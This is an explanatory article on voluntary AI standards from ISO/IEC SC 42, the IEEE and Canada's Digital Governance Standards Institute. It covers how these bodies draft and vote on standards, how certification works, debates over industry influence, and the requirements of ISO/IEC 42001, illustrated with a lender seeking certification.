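# Voluntary AI standards from ISO/IEC, the IEEE and Canada: contents, drafting, legal role and measured effects

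## What a voluntary AI standard is and who writes them

A voluntary AI standard is a document that tells organisations how to build, manage or describe artificial intelligence systems. A committee at a recognised standards body agrees the text, and nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. Engineers have long used such standards for screw threads and electrical plugs, but AI standards are much newer. Many of them deal more with how an organisation runs its AI work than with how well the software performs. They cover who is responsible for a system, which risks someone has to assess before launch, and what records to keep.

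Three of the bodies that write voluntary AI standards are a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two big international standards organisations; the IEEE, an association of engineers; and Canada's Digital Governance Standards Institute. The practical question is whether these standards change the AI systems that people encounter when they apply for a loan, a job or a benefit.

### Standards, laws, codes and policies

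ISO/IEC's (2021) rules for drafting their own documents give the usual definition of a standard: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for common and repeated use. Consensus here means general agreement and does not require unanimity.

A law differs from a voluntary standard in who makes it and in what happens to people who ignore it. Jean Monnet Program (2025) teaching material on trade law distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory. The ISO/IEC drafting rules also treat standards as voluntary, but add that legislation or a contract can create an obligation by referring to one. According to the Canadian Digital Governance Standards Institute, a regulation may incorporate a standard, a buyer may write it into a tender, or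 a customer may insist on a certificate. The institute warns that even without any of these, a company that falls short of a relevant voluntary standard could face a lawsuit. European law has a softer mechanism, the presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows certain standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

A code of ethics states values, such as fairness or respect for privacy, usually in words too general for an outsider to check. A company policy can be more precise, but a single firm writes it for itself and can change it at any time. These categories overlap. A standard may require an organisation to have a policy, and the Canadian AI standard offers smaller organisations a way to bring their practice into line with the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Those principles are closer to a code of ethics.

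### What "shall" does

In an ISO or IEC document, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Drafters keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a country's law. The ISO/IEC rules define a requirement as a set of objectively verifiable criteria from which an organisation cannot deviate if it wants to claim conformance. A recommendation presents one course of action as particularly suitable without excluding others.

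KANBrief (2015), a German newsletter on standards and workplace safety, spelled out the consequence: users can ignore recommendations and still comply, although a judge might later take the view that they ought to have known and followed them. Its writers thought "should" had no place in a standard at all and belonged in guidance documents. ISO and IEC allow both verbs, and several kinds of document:

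- An International Standard with requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, is the main AI example.
- An International Standard with guidance only. One example in OIML's *International Standards on AI*, a list kept by the international organisation for legal metrology, is ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management.
- A Technical Specification. ISO uses this form where the technology is still developing or a committee cannot yet agree on a full standard. It may contain requirements.
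- A Technical Report, which collects survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art. ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias in AI systems, is one. Under the 2021 drafting rules a Technical Report may contain no requirements, and no recommendations or permissions either.

An auditor can certify a company only against requirements. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance, so a company that reads it and rejects all of its advice has not violated it. A certifier could turn the guidance into its own checklist and audit against that, but the certificate would then show only that the company met the checklist. Some Technical Specifications contain requirements and could in principle support a certificate.

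Two further drafting rules affect what an AI standard can require. The first is that committees may include only requirements that someone can verify. The ISO/IEC rules forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. "Sufficiently fair" would presumably fail for the same reason, unless the committee could agree on a test and a threshold.

The second rule is that drafters should prefer performance requirements to design requirements. For a table, which is the rule book's example, they should specify the load it must bear and how stable it must be, not that it has four wooden legs. They should also normally specify tests of the finished product rather than the manufacturing process, except for products such as pressure vessels, where the process must be inspected.

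A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews, so its requirements are almost entirely about process. A plausible reason for this approach in AI is that an auditor can verify that an impact assessment (a documented study of how a system may affect people) exists, is dated and went to the right manager, while it is much harder to agree on one performance test that suits credit scoring, hiring and medical imaging. However, an organisation can fully meet a process requirement without its software performing any better.

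### The three bodies

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national bodies, one for each country. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers nearly everything else apart from telecommunications, according to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*. The two share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes the AI standards. SC 42 was created in 2017, according to ISO, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. Countries cast the votes, but outside organisations can take part as liaisons, including the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the IEEE. SC 42 is best known for ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system,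 meaning the policies, roles, processes and records of an organisation that develops or uses AI.

The IEEE, or Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association whose members are individual engineers and scientists, not countries. Companies can also join its standards arm. Wi-Fi is one of its standards. In 2016 it began an initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, which produced a long document of principles and recommendations called *Ethically Aligned Design* and led to a family of standards numbered from 7000 upwards. The best known, IEEE 7000 of 2021, describes a process engineers can use to bring ethical values into the design of a system. The IEEE competes with ISO and IEC in some fields and works with them in others, such as systems engineering, where the ISO/IEC/IEEE (2026) guidelines carry all three names.

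Canada's Digital Governance Standards Institute is much smaller. It is part of the Digital Governance Council, formerly the CIO Strategy Council, and the Standards Council of Canada has accredited it to develop national standards. According to the charter attached to the institute's *Request for Recognition as a Standard Setter* (2024), the Digital Governance Council's members are organisations operating in Canada, which pay 20,000 Canadian dollars a year. The technical committees that write the standards are open to anyone and free to join.

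The Digital Governance Standards Institute's AI standard first appeared as CAN/CIOSC 101, *Ethical Design and Use of Automated Decision Systems*. Such systems are software that makes or supports decisions about people. The standard is now numbered CAN/DGSI 101, and its new title refers to AI and to small and medium organisations. According to the OECD's *CAN/DGSI 101* page, it sets minimum requirements for organisations that typically have fewer than 500 employees, and it covers machine learning used for automated decisions, including generative AI. The institute's *Work Program* (2026) lists the standard as under maintenance since June 2026, so the wording may change.

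### Who checks whom

Conformity assessment means checking something against a standard. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines it as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" and sorts the checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the organisation examines itself or hires a consultant to do so on its behalf, and the resulting statement is called a declaration. A second-party check is done by someone with an interest as a user, such as a government purchasing office examining a supplier. A third-party check is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. If the third-party check is successful, the resulting written statement is called certification.

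ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo to advertise one. A company that describes itself as "ISO certified" has paid an outside firm, such as BSI, DNV or Bureau Veritas, to audit it against an ISO standard. In Canada, by contrast, the Digital Governance Council both sets standards, through its institute, and certifies organisations.

Accreditation bodies check the certifiers and formally recognize those that are competent and impartial. Most countries have a national accreditor. The United States has ANAB, which is a wholly owned subsidiary of ANSI, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released*. ANSI also runs the SC 42 secretariat. An international association, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, sets the common framework for accreditors. It took over that role from the International Accreditation Forum, which closed on 1 January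 2026.

The accreditor recognises the certifier, and the certifier audits the organisation. ISO says that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable, so two certificates to the same standard can involve quite different checks.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets the rules for organisations that certify AI management systems. It bars a certifier from advising its own certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out their internal audits under any name. Each auditor needs at least four years' full-time work in IT or data protection, plus at least one year working with AI systems. One year is not much for someone who has to judge whether a client has understood the risks of its models, though the audit team as a whole must cover the relevant technical field.

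The client may also withhold sensitive information, such as source code or raw data. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether any relevant information is too sensitive to show, then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without it. If it can, the audit goes ahead, and the client can be certified without the auditors seeing its code.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines an organisation's management system, and ISO/IEC require the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. If a lender uses software to score loan applications, its certificate supports the claim that the lender has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept records. The certificate does not include the software's error rate or compare how the software treats different groups of applicants.

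Certifying the software would be a separate process under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, services and processes (ISO/IEC, 2012). A product certification scheme can reuse the results of a management-system audit to avoid duplicate work. ISO/IEC 42007, on how to design assessment schemes for AI systems themselves, is still a draft, and OIML lists it as open for comment until 3 November 2026.

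### Four steps from text to system behaviour

Suppose a standard requires the lender to study, before launch, how its scoring software affects different groups of applicants. Four things have to happen for that requirement to make a difference to an applicant.

1. The text demands something, meaning a requirement that the lender was not already meeting and could not satisfy with a form of words.
2. The lender, and others like it, adopt the standard.
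3. Their practice changes. Staff carry out the study, and managers act on what it finds.
4. The software then behaves differently, for example by wrongly refusing fewer creditworthy people.

Evidence on step 1 comes mostly from reading the standard, which doesn't require access to a company. A reader can check whether a clause uses "shall" or "should", whether an auditor could verify it, and whether it concerns the system's performance or only the organisation's paperwork. Comparing the text with existing law and ordinary practice shows how much it adds.

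The evidence for step 2 consists of certificate counts, surveys, company disclosures and contracts. ISO publishes a survey of valid certificates by country for its main management-system standards. The CertSearch database includes only accredited certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*. These counts miss every organisation that follows a standard without seeking a certificate. The gap is probably widest for the Canadian standard, which anyone can download free and apply without telling anyone. The OECD invites users to submit examples on its page about the standard. The page shows none, but that is weak evidence that the standard is unused, since few organisations have a reason to submit one.

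Case studies, interviews and staff surveys are most useful at step 3, as are experiments that give some engineers or managers a code or a design method and compare their decisions with those of others who did not receive one. The danger at this step is decoupling, in which an organisation holds the certificate but its daily work does not change. Surveys detect decoupling poorly because the respondents are often responsible for the certificate. Certifiers see more, but confidentiality agreements limit what they can disclose.

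Checking step 4 requires measurements of the system itself, such as error rates, approval rates across groups, complaints and incidents. Ideally these would cover the periods before and after adoption, and include comparable organisations that did not adopt. Simply comparing certified and uncertified firms can mislead, because careful firms may be more likely to seek certificates and their software may have been better all along. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because the lender may have switched to a better model in the same year for commercial reasons. Randomly assigning companies to adopt a standard would address both problems, but researchers can rarely do this. Standards for quality, environmental management and information security are much older, so studies of them can follow steps 2 to 4 over many years and many firms. Applying their results to AI, however, means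 assuming that AI standards work in a similar way.

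## How the three bodies draft, vote on and publish standards

SC 42, the IEEE and the Canadian institute draft, vote on and publish standards differently. Their procedures affect how long a standard takes to produce, who can afford to read it and whose views it includes.

### How SC 42 began

SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, resolved at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok to create SC 42 and appoint Wael William Diab, from the United States, as chair. SC 42 first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018, and the management boards of ISO and IEC completed its approval in May, according to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025).

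At first it was unclear whether the committee could deal with the social effects of AI, because its programme of work excluded "societal concerns". In Beijing the members passed a resolution asking ISO's technical management board to lift the exclusion. They acknowledged that "societal concerns" was a very broad term and that some of what it covered lay outside JTC 1's remit. The board agreed.

A meeting-by-meeting record from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) shows how SC 42 then took up the subject. In October 2018 SC 42 assigned it to the working groups on trustworthiness and on use cases. In April 2019 it approved a first project, an overview of ethical and societal concerns, but only as a Technical Report, which contains no requirements. In April 2022 it agreed to ballot a proposal for a standard on AI impact assessment, and a year later it agreed to ballot one for guidance on addressing societal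 concerns.

### From proposal to publication

The procedure is in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which ISO/IEC (2026) have just rewritten. Until recently, JTC 1, ISO and IEC each had their own supplement to the rules. ISO (2026) told its committees in a letter that a single rulebook would replace all of these from 5 October 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 went through the procedure under earlier editions, so some details may have been different.

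A committee can start by registering an idea as a preliminary work item, which lapses if it makes no progress within 24 months. A full International Standard then normally goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on a proposal, normally over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting are in favour, and at least five of the supporters name experts to do the work |
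| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | The group reaches consensus |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft for 8 to 16 weeks | The chair judges that there is consensus; in case of doubt, a two-thirds vote may be enough |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
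| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | Same thresholds as at the enquiry stage |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish within six weeks | No further vote |

Participating members must vote and contribute to meetings. Observer members receive the documents and may comment. But every national body can vote at the enquiry and approval stages, whatever its status in the committee. Abstentions and votes against a draft without technical comments do not count.

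The limit on votes against can block a draft that has two-thirds support. SC 42 had 49 participating members in 2025, and Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. If all 49 voted and nobody else did, 33 votes in favour would meet the two-thirds requirement, but 13 votes against would be more than a quarter and would block the draft.

Technical changes are no longer possible by the final vote, so the wording depends heavily on the working groups. Participating members appoint experts to these groups, and some outside organisations may do so too. The experts act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent their country.

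The committee stage depends on the chair's judgement. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide, case by case, who counts as a concerned interest and whether opposition is sustained. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but if they fail they can record it and carry on, and the objectors can appeal. This wide discretion matters most to groups without a vote, because they cannot oppose the text in a later ballot.

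Technical Specifications and Technical Reports do not have to go through the enquiry stage. A Technical Specification needs a two-thirds vote of participating members, and a Technical Report needs only a simple majority.

ISO/IEC 42001 took a little over four years from the first formal step to publication. In October 2019, in Tokyo, SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management-system standard. Committees have to justify the need for a management-system standard, and SC 42 approved its justification study in April 2020. In October 2020 it approved the project plan and gave the work to the working group on foundational standards. ISO/IEC (2023) published the 51-page standard on 18 December 2023.

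A similar project could take about as long today. Under the 2026 rules, a project is automatically cancelled if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. A first edition can then stand for up to five years before the committee must review it. That is a long time in AI, and it may be another reason for SC 42 to prefer requirements about how an organisation works, since these do not go out of date whenever a new type of model appears.

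### Who takes part in SC 42

In its 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reported 75 national bodies, about 15% more than a year before. Of these, 49 were participating members and 26 were observers, and about a third came from developing countries. The committee also reported over 800 individual experts and said about 250 people attended a typical plenary, the twice-yearly meeting of the full committee, half of them online.

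Not all member countries attend the meetings. Enterprise Singapore, the government agency hosting the April 2026 plenary, expected more than 35 national bodies, or roughly half the membership, and over 250 experts (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). Standards Australia (2025) had expected more than 180 experts at the Sydney meeting six months earlier. Officials at the Singapore meeting called for more participation from emerging economies, the news service MLex reported.

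The offices are concentrated in fewer countries than the membership. The 2025 plan lists 19 posts, including those of the convenors who lead the working groups. Four are held by people listed under the United States, including the chair and the committee manager, and four by people listed under Ireland. Japan has three, the United Kingdom has two, and Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa and Switzerland have one each. Developing countries make up about a third of the members but hold at most two posts, and only one if China is not counted as a developing country.

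Part of the American share comes from ANSI's role as secretariat, because the national body that runs a secretariat also nominates the chair. The parent committee must approve the nominee by a two-thirds majority, and ISO now encourages secretariats to consider candidates from other countries. Diab's current term as chair runs until the end of 2027, ten years after the founding resolution.

These posts do not give the United States control over what the committee works on. At the October 2024 plenary in Versailles, the committee considered a proposal, with an editor from India, for guidance on the quality of data that generative AI produces. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected, and four other countries abstained. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record that the committee sent the proposal to ballot anyway. The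 following year's plan listed the subject among the committee's new areas of work. A proposal, with an editor from China, for a framework to describe machine-learning models also went to ballot over British and American objections.

The Versailles decisions were about which projects to start, so they are little evidence of who shapes the wording afterwards. Project editors probably affect the wording more than plenary delegates do. The editors SC 42 reappointed at Versailles came from countries including Austria, Canada, India, Korea and Sweden, a wider range than its officers came from.

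ISO lists 26 of SC 42's outside liaisons in category A, the highest level. These organizations can attend committee meetings, comment on drafts, propose new projects and appoint experts to working groups. Besides the consumer and trade-union federations, they include the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups. The list also includes UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and several industry bodies, such as MedTech Europe.

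The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has category C status, which limits it to the working group level. It cannot convene a group or lead a project, and it can attend plenaries only as an invited observer.

Liaisons in either category cannot vote. Committees should treat their comments like those from national bodies, but a national body can vote against the draft if its comment is ignored. A category A liaison must be a non-profit organisation with members worldwide or across a broad region, and two-thirds of the participating members that vote must accept it. A tenants' association worried about screening software would not qualify, so it would have to persuade its national body to take up the issue.

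### The IEEE and Canadian routes

The IEEE starts a standard by authorising a project, which one of its technical societies sponsors. The idea for IEEE 7000 came from the IEEE's ethics initiative, announced in April 2016, and it was the first standards project the initiative recommended. The project had approval by September 2016, according to IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE-CS Sponsors IEEE and IEEE-SA's New Project Defining Model Processes* (2016). The working group scheduled its first meeting for that month in Piscataway, New Jersey, and registered participants could join online. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, was one of the lead developers.

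When a working group like this one finishes its draft, individuals who have signed up for the ballot vote on it, so an engineer who disagrees with their country's standards body can still vote against the draft. In SC 42, the same engineer could argue within the working group, but the national body would cast the vote. But no one at the IEEE has the job of gathering a country's views, including those of people who would never think of joining an engineering committee. The IEEE route was no faster in this case, since the standard came out in 2021, five years after the project began.

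Canada's standard took about a year to draft. The CIO Strategy Council, as it was then called, brought in more than 100 experts, according to Global Government Forum's *Canadian CIO group publishes national AI standard* (2019). The Standards Council of Canada accredited the organisation in April 2019, and it published the standard by early October. If drafting continued until publication, it must have started months before the accreditation. Draft national standards in Canada also go out for public comment before approval.

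Alex Benay, who co-chaired the council, described the process as completely transparent and open to everyone, and said that government, banks, insurers, energy companies, provinces and non-governmental organisations all took part. Benay gave no numbers for each group and had a stake in the standard's success. Benay had been Canada's chief information officer, but by then worked for MindBridge Ai, a technology company, and hoped that Canadian banks and governments would refuse to buy technology that did not meet the standard.

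A single country can move faster than 75 national bodies, and a new organisation has fewer existing standards to stay consistent with. But the Canadian text did not need votes from dozens of countries with different laws, so its success at home is weak evidence that others would accept it.

### Who can read the texts

The Canadian standard was free from the start. The IEEE sells most of its standards but has offered IEEE 7000 and several related ones free through a special programme. ISO and IEC normally sell theirs. IEC's online store prices ISO/IEC 42001 in Swiss francs and lists only an English version.

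ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their joint standards, including the drafts. National bodies may adopt a standard and republish it as their own, as Singapore did with ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024. In April 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, freely available. Free access to that standard helps people understand the vocabulary, but they still have to pay to read the requirements a certified company has agreed to meet.

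The price of a standard is small next to the cost of an audit for a company preparing for one, but it matters more to other people. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the applicant cannot check what the certificate covers without buying the standard or finding a library that has it. Journalists and small charities have the same problem. The usual defence of charging is that sales help fund standards development. If ISO and IEC gave up that income, the money would have to come from governments or higher membership fees, and large companies might be the most willing to pay.

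Drafts are even harder to get. Anyone can see the titles of SC 42's projects on ISO's website, but reading the working documents requires a login. A member of the public who wants to influence a clause therefore usually has to go through a national body before the text is final.

### Does industry dominate?

Critics of AI standardisation argue that companies are writing the rules they will later claim to follow. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted who sits on the European AI standards committee. That committee is separate from SC 42 and writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. The same count would be difficult to make for SC 42 from its public lists of officers, which give each person's country but not their employer.

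David Filip convenes SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, and the committee lists Filip under Ireland's national body. Filip is also senior director of standards and industry development at Huawei's research centre in Ireland, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026). Convenors have to set aside their national position while they run a group, but that rule doesn't cover loyalty to an employer.

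People from industry also chair committees at other levels. The chair of JTC 1 comes from Intel, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Plenary 2025, Singapore* (2025). IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists two chairs for the national AI standards committee, which represents the country in SC 42. One is an executive at the audit and consulting firm KPMG, and the other is a director at AI Singapore, a national AI programme.

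At a public side event during the April 2026 plenary week, a panel on gaps in AI standards had speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The other two panelists came from government agencies, and none represented consumers or workers. The speakers were not drafting standards at this event.

Money is a plausible explanation for the imbalance. SC 42 had 61 active projects in 2025, and in the 18 months to October of that year it met in Seoul, Versailles, Delhi and Sydney. A large technology company can pay several people to follow that work for years, but a consumer organisation with two policy staff cannot, even when it can attend online.

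The critics' best argument is that these committees make value judgments as well as technical ones. Engineers can measure whether an electrical plug overheats, and almost everyone agrees that it should not. A committee writing a standard on bias in credit scoring faces harder questions, such as which groups to compare, whether it is worse to refuse a good borrower or accept a bad one, and how big a gap between groups is tolerable. Engineers can calculate the gap, but they have no special authority to decide how much is acceptable. Legislators make such choices in public and can lose their seats over them. A committee that leaves the choice to each company is also making a value judgment, and one that companies are likely to welcome.

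Defenders of the system reply that it is open. Any national body can join SC 42, and the rules require each one to take account of all relevant interests in its country. Committees must respond to every comment on a draft. In 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1 published a paper on how national bodies are trying to involve local consumer groups. SC 42's programme now includes a project that the OECD proposed.

Openness is a weaker answer to the objection than it sounds, because people who have the right to attend still need funding for their time. A national body can also consult widely but give consumer groups little weight in its final position.

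The argument from expertise is better, because people who build and test AI systems know which measurements are possible and which requirements an auditor could verify. Without them, a committee would probably write clauses that sounded strict but meant little in practice. This is a reason to involve engineers in designing a test, but it does not show that they should also choose the pass mark.

Defenders also point to consensus, which makes it hard for any one company to push a text through. Huawei, Intel and OpenAI have different commercial interests, and their employees may well block each other's proposals. But rivals want the same thing on some questions. If most of the companies involved prefer requirements that are cheap to meet, competition between them will not make the text stricter, and the search for consensus gives them many chances to soften it.

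The public record partly supports the critics' charge. People from industry hold some important posts, and consumer groups and unions can take part in SC 42 only through a national body or as non-voting liaisons. But the record does not show that companies weakened any particular clause of ISO/IEC 42001.

Even a complete count of members could not show that either. Many of the 800 experts may do very little, and inactivity is common enough that the rules include a procedure for removing experts who stop contributing. A few people who write the first draft and attend every meeting could have more influence than all the rest. An expert's employer is also an imperfect guide to their opinions, since an engineer at a large company may argue for strict testing and an academic may depend on industry funding.

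Organizations without a vote can also influence standards. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, became a non-voting liaison after the Versailles meeting in 2024. About a year later, it reported that two SC 42 standards on AI testing, both close to publication, referred to its benchmarks. Whether this influence was good or bad depends on the quality of the benchmarks.

Successive drafts and the comments on them would provide better evidence. After an enquiry vote, the secretariat must produce a report that includes every comment and its own observations on each. With those reports and the successive drafts of ISO/IEC 42001, a researcher could trace who asked for a requirement to become a recommendation, and whether it did. However, the reports go to the national bodies, and even a researcher who obtained them might find a comment listed only under a country's name, without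 the company or charity that first suggested it.

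## What the ISO/IEC committee's AI standards require

In December 2020 ISO listed six published documents from SC 42 and 22 under development. By September 2025 the committee counted 40 published documents, and iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a later but undated list from an online standards shop, has 45. Judging by their summaries, only a few of these documents set requirements. About a third are Technical Reports, which cannot set requirements, and many of the International Standards define terms, describe methods or give advice.

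The table sorts the documents that matter most for software that makes decisions about people.

| Function | Documents | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989 | Definitions |
| AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for organisations, plus guidance |
| Auditing | ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for certifiers |
| Risk management | ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance |
| Impact assessment | ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance |
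| Data quality | ISO/IEC 5259 series | Requirements for managing data quality in part 3; terms, measures, processes and governance in the other parts |
| Bias | TR 24027 and TS 12791 | Ways to measure bias; techniques for reducing it |
| Explainability | TS 6254 | Methods, with guidance on where each applies |
| Transparency | ISO/IEC 12792 | A taxonomy of the information people may need about a system |
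| Robustness | TR 24029-1 and ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Background on existing methods; a methodology for mathematical proofs |
| Testing | TS 42119-2 and TS 4213 | Requirements and guidance on applying software-testing standards to AI; ways to measure how well a model classifies |

The technical documents mostly help an organisation to measure or describe a system. ISO/IEC 24029-2, for example, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proofs to establish how a neural network behaves. A lender could use them to prove that, for a given applicant, no change in stated income within a limit the lender must choose, such as 1%, would turn an approval into a refusal.

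TS 6254 matches methods of explanation to objectives and to stages in a system's life, because people need explanations for different reasons. A developer looking for a fault, for example, needs a different explanation from an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused them. ISO/IEC 12792 takes a similar approach to transparency, classifying the kinds of information that different people may want.

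None of this specifies how good a company's system has to be. ISO/IEC 5259-3 sets requirements for how an organisation manages the quality of its data but defines no detailed methods or metrics. According to iTeh, TR 24028, a survey of trustworthiness in AI, excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. TR 24368, on ethical and societal concerns, does not advocate any particular set of values.

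ISO/IEC 42005 advises on how and when in a system's life to carry out an impact assessment, what to record, and how to link the results to risk management. It came out in May 2025, almost a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 made impact assessments a requirement, so the first companies to seek certificates had to design their assessments without this guidance.

In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) analysed more than 40 regulatory documents, including ISO/IEC 42005. They concluded that risk-assessment frameworks set out detailed structures but give too little help with applying them. This finding covers laws and standards together, not ISO/IEC 42005 specifically.

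### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

In ISO/IEC 42001, or ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) to use the first words of its title, the requirements fill only about 12 pages. Guidance on putting them into practice takes up another 25. The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions, and the requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Clause 4, context. The organisation works out which laws, contracts and other issues affect its AI work, and what role it plays for its systems, such as developer or user. It identifies the interested parties and decides which of their requirements the management system will address. It then sets the scope of the system in writing.
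- Clause 5, leadership. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system.
- Clause 6, planning. The organisation sets objectives and risk criteria. It defines how it will assess risks, treat them and assess impacts on people.
- Clause 7, support. This covers resources, staff competence and awareness, communication and documents.
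- Clause 8, operation. The organisation carries out the assessments and treatments that it designed under clause 6.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation. The organisation monitors and measures results and audits itself, and top management reviews the findings.
- Clause 10, improvement. When the organisation finds that it has not met a requirement, it corrects the problem and tries to remove the cause.

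Other ISO management-system standards have the same clause numbers and much of the same wording. A company with an information-security certificate already runs internal audits and management reviews, so it can extend them to AI. Some of the shared wording has little to do with AI, such as the requirement that every organisation determine whether climate change is a relevant issue.

The clauses follow a plan-do-check-act cycle (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). Roughly, clauses 4 to 7 cover planning, clause 8 doing, clause 9 checking and clause 10 acting. For example, if a lender's monitoring shows that refusals in one region have doubled since a model update, the lender should find and fix the cause, then change its plans so that the next update does not cause the same problem.

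Clause 4 lets the organisation decide which interested parties are relevant and which of their requirements it will address, although the definition of an interested party includes anyone whom a decision can affect, such as a loan applicant. The clause also lets the organisation set the scope of the management system. If it certifies a single department, "top management" means the people who run that department, and the rest of the company is out of scope.

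### Risk assessment, impact assessment and controls

Most of what is specific to AI is in clause 6. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then has to:

1. identify risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives;
2. analyse the possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, and how likely they are;
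3. compare the results with its criteria and decide which risks to deal with first;
4. choose how to treat them, and get approval from designated managers for the treatment plan and for any risk that remains.

Repeating the assessment should give consistent, valid and comparable results, so a manager's hunch would not do.

The organisation must also carry out a separate impact assessment to determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. This matters because the risk assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives. Suppose a lender's only AI objectives are lower defaults and faster decisions. Creditworthy people whom the model wrongly refuses may never complain, and they cost the lender little beyond some lost interest. A risk assessment based on those two objectives could easily miss the harm to these people,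 which is the kind of harm an impact assessment is mainly meant to identify.

The organisation treats a risk by choosing controls, which can be any process, policy, device or practice that maintains or changes the risk. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, a web reference page, lists the subjects of these objectives as policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and third parties.

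Each of the controls in Annex A is individually optional, and Mohandas, in an introduction to the standard, describes them as controls that organisations "may implement". But an organisation must compare the controls it has chosen with Annex A to check that it has not left out a necessary one. It must then produce a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and excluded. It may also add controls of its own.

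A lender that buys its scoring model, for example, might exclude some controls on design and development because the supplier does that work. An auditor should then examine more closely how the lender checks the supplier. The reasons ISO/IEC accept for excluding a control include that the risk assessment found it unnecessary or that no outside rule requires it.

Annex B gives guidance on each control. The organisation must consider this guidance but need not follow it. Annex C is purely informative. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows that Annex C covers possible objectives, such as privacy, safety and robustness, and sources of risk, such as the level of automation.

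A note in the definitions reads, "Controls may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." An organisation can therefore have a control in place without the risk going down. Clause 9 is partly meant to catch this, but it works only if the organisation measures the right things.

### A lender gets certified

Suppose a lender built its own credit-scoring model from ten years of loan records and also uses AI to screen job applications. It limits the scope of its management system to consumer credit scoring, which the standard allows. A certificate has to state its scope, so a careful reader could see that it does not cover hiring, but an advertisement that only mentions the certificate might not make that clear.

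The lender's managers adopt an AI policy and put the head of credit risk in charge. The risk assessment identifies two main risks. The model may turn down too many applicants from some groups, and it may become less accurate when the economy changes. For the first risk, the managers decide not to accept a gap of more than 20 percentage points in approval rates between any two groups. The impact assessment describes how a wrongful refusal can affect a family that needs to replace a car.

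The statement of applicability includes controls on data quality, testing, event logs and information for applicants. It leaves out several controls on third parties, on the grounds that the lender built the model itself. The lender then runs the system for a few months, carries out an internal audit and holds a management review.

The outside audit comes next. Its general rules are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, and an initial audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents and judge whether the lender is ready. They would want to see the scope, the policy, the risk criteria, both assessments, the statement of applicability and the results of the internal audit. If a document is missing, the lender usually faces a delay rather than a failed audit.

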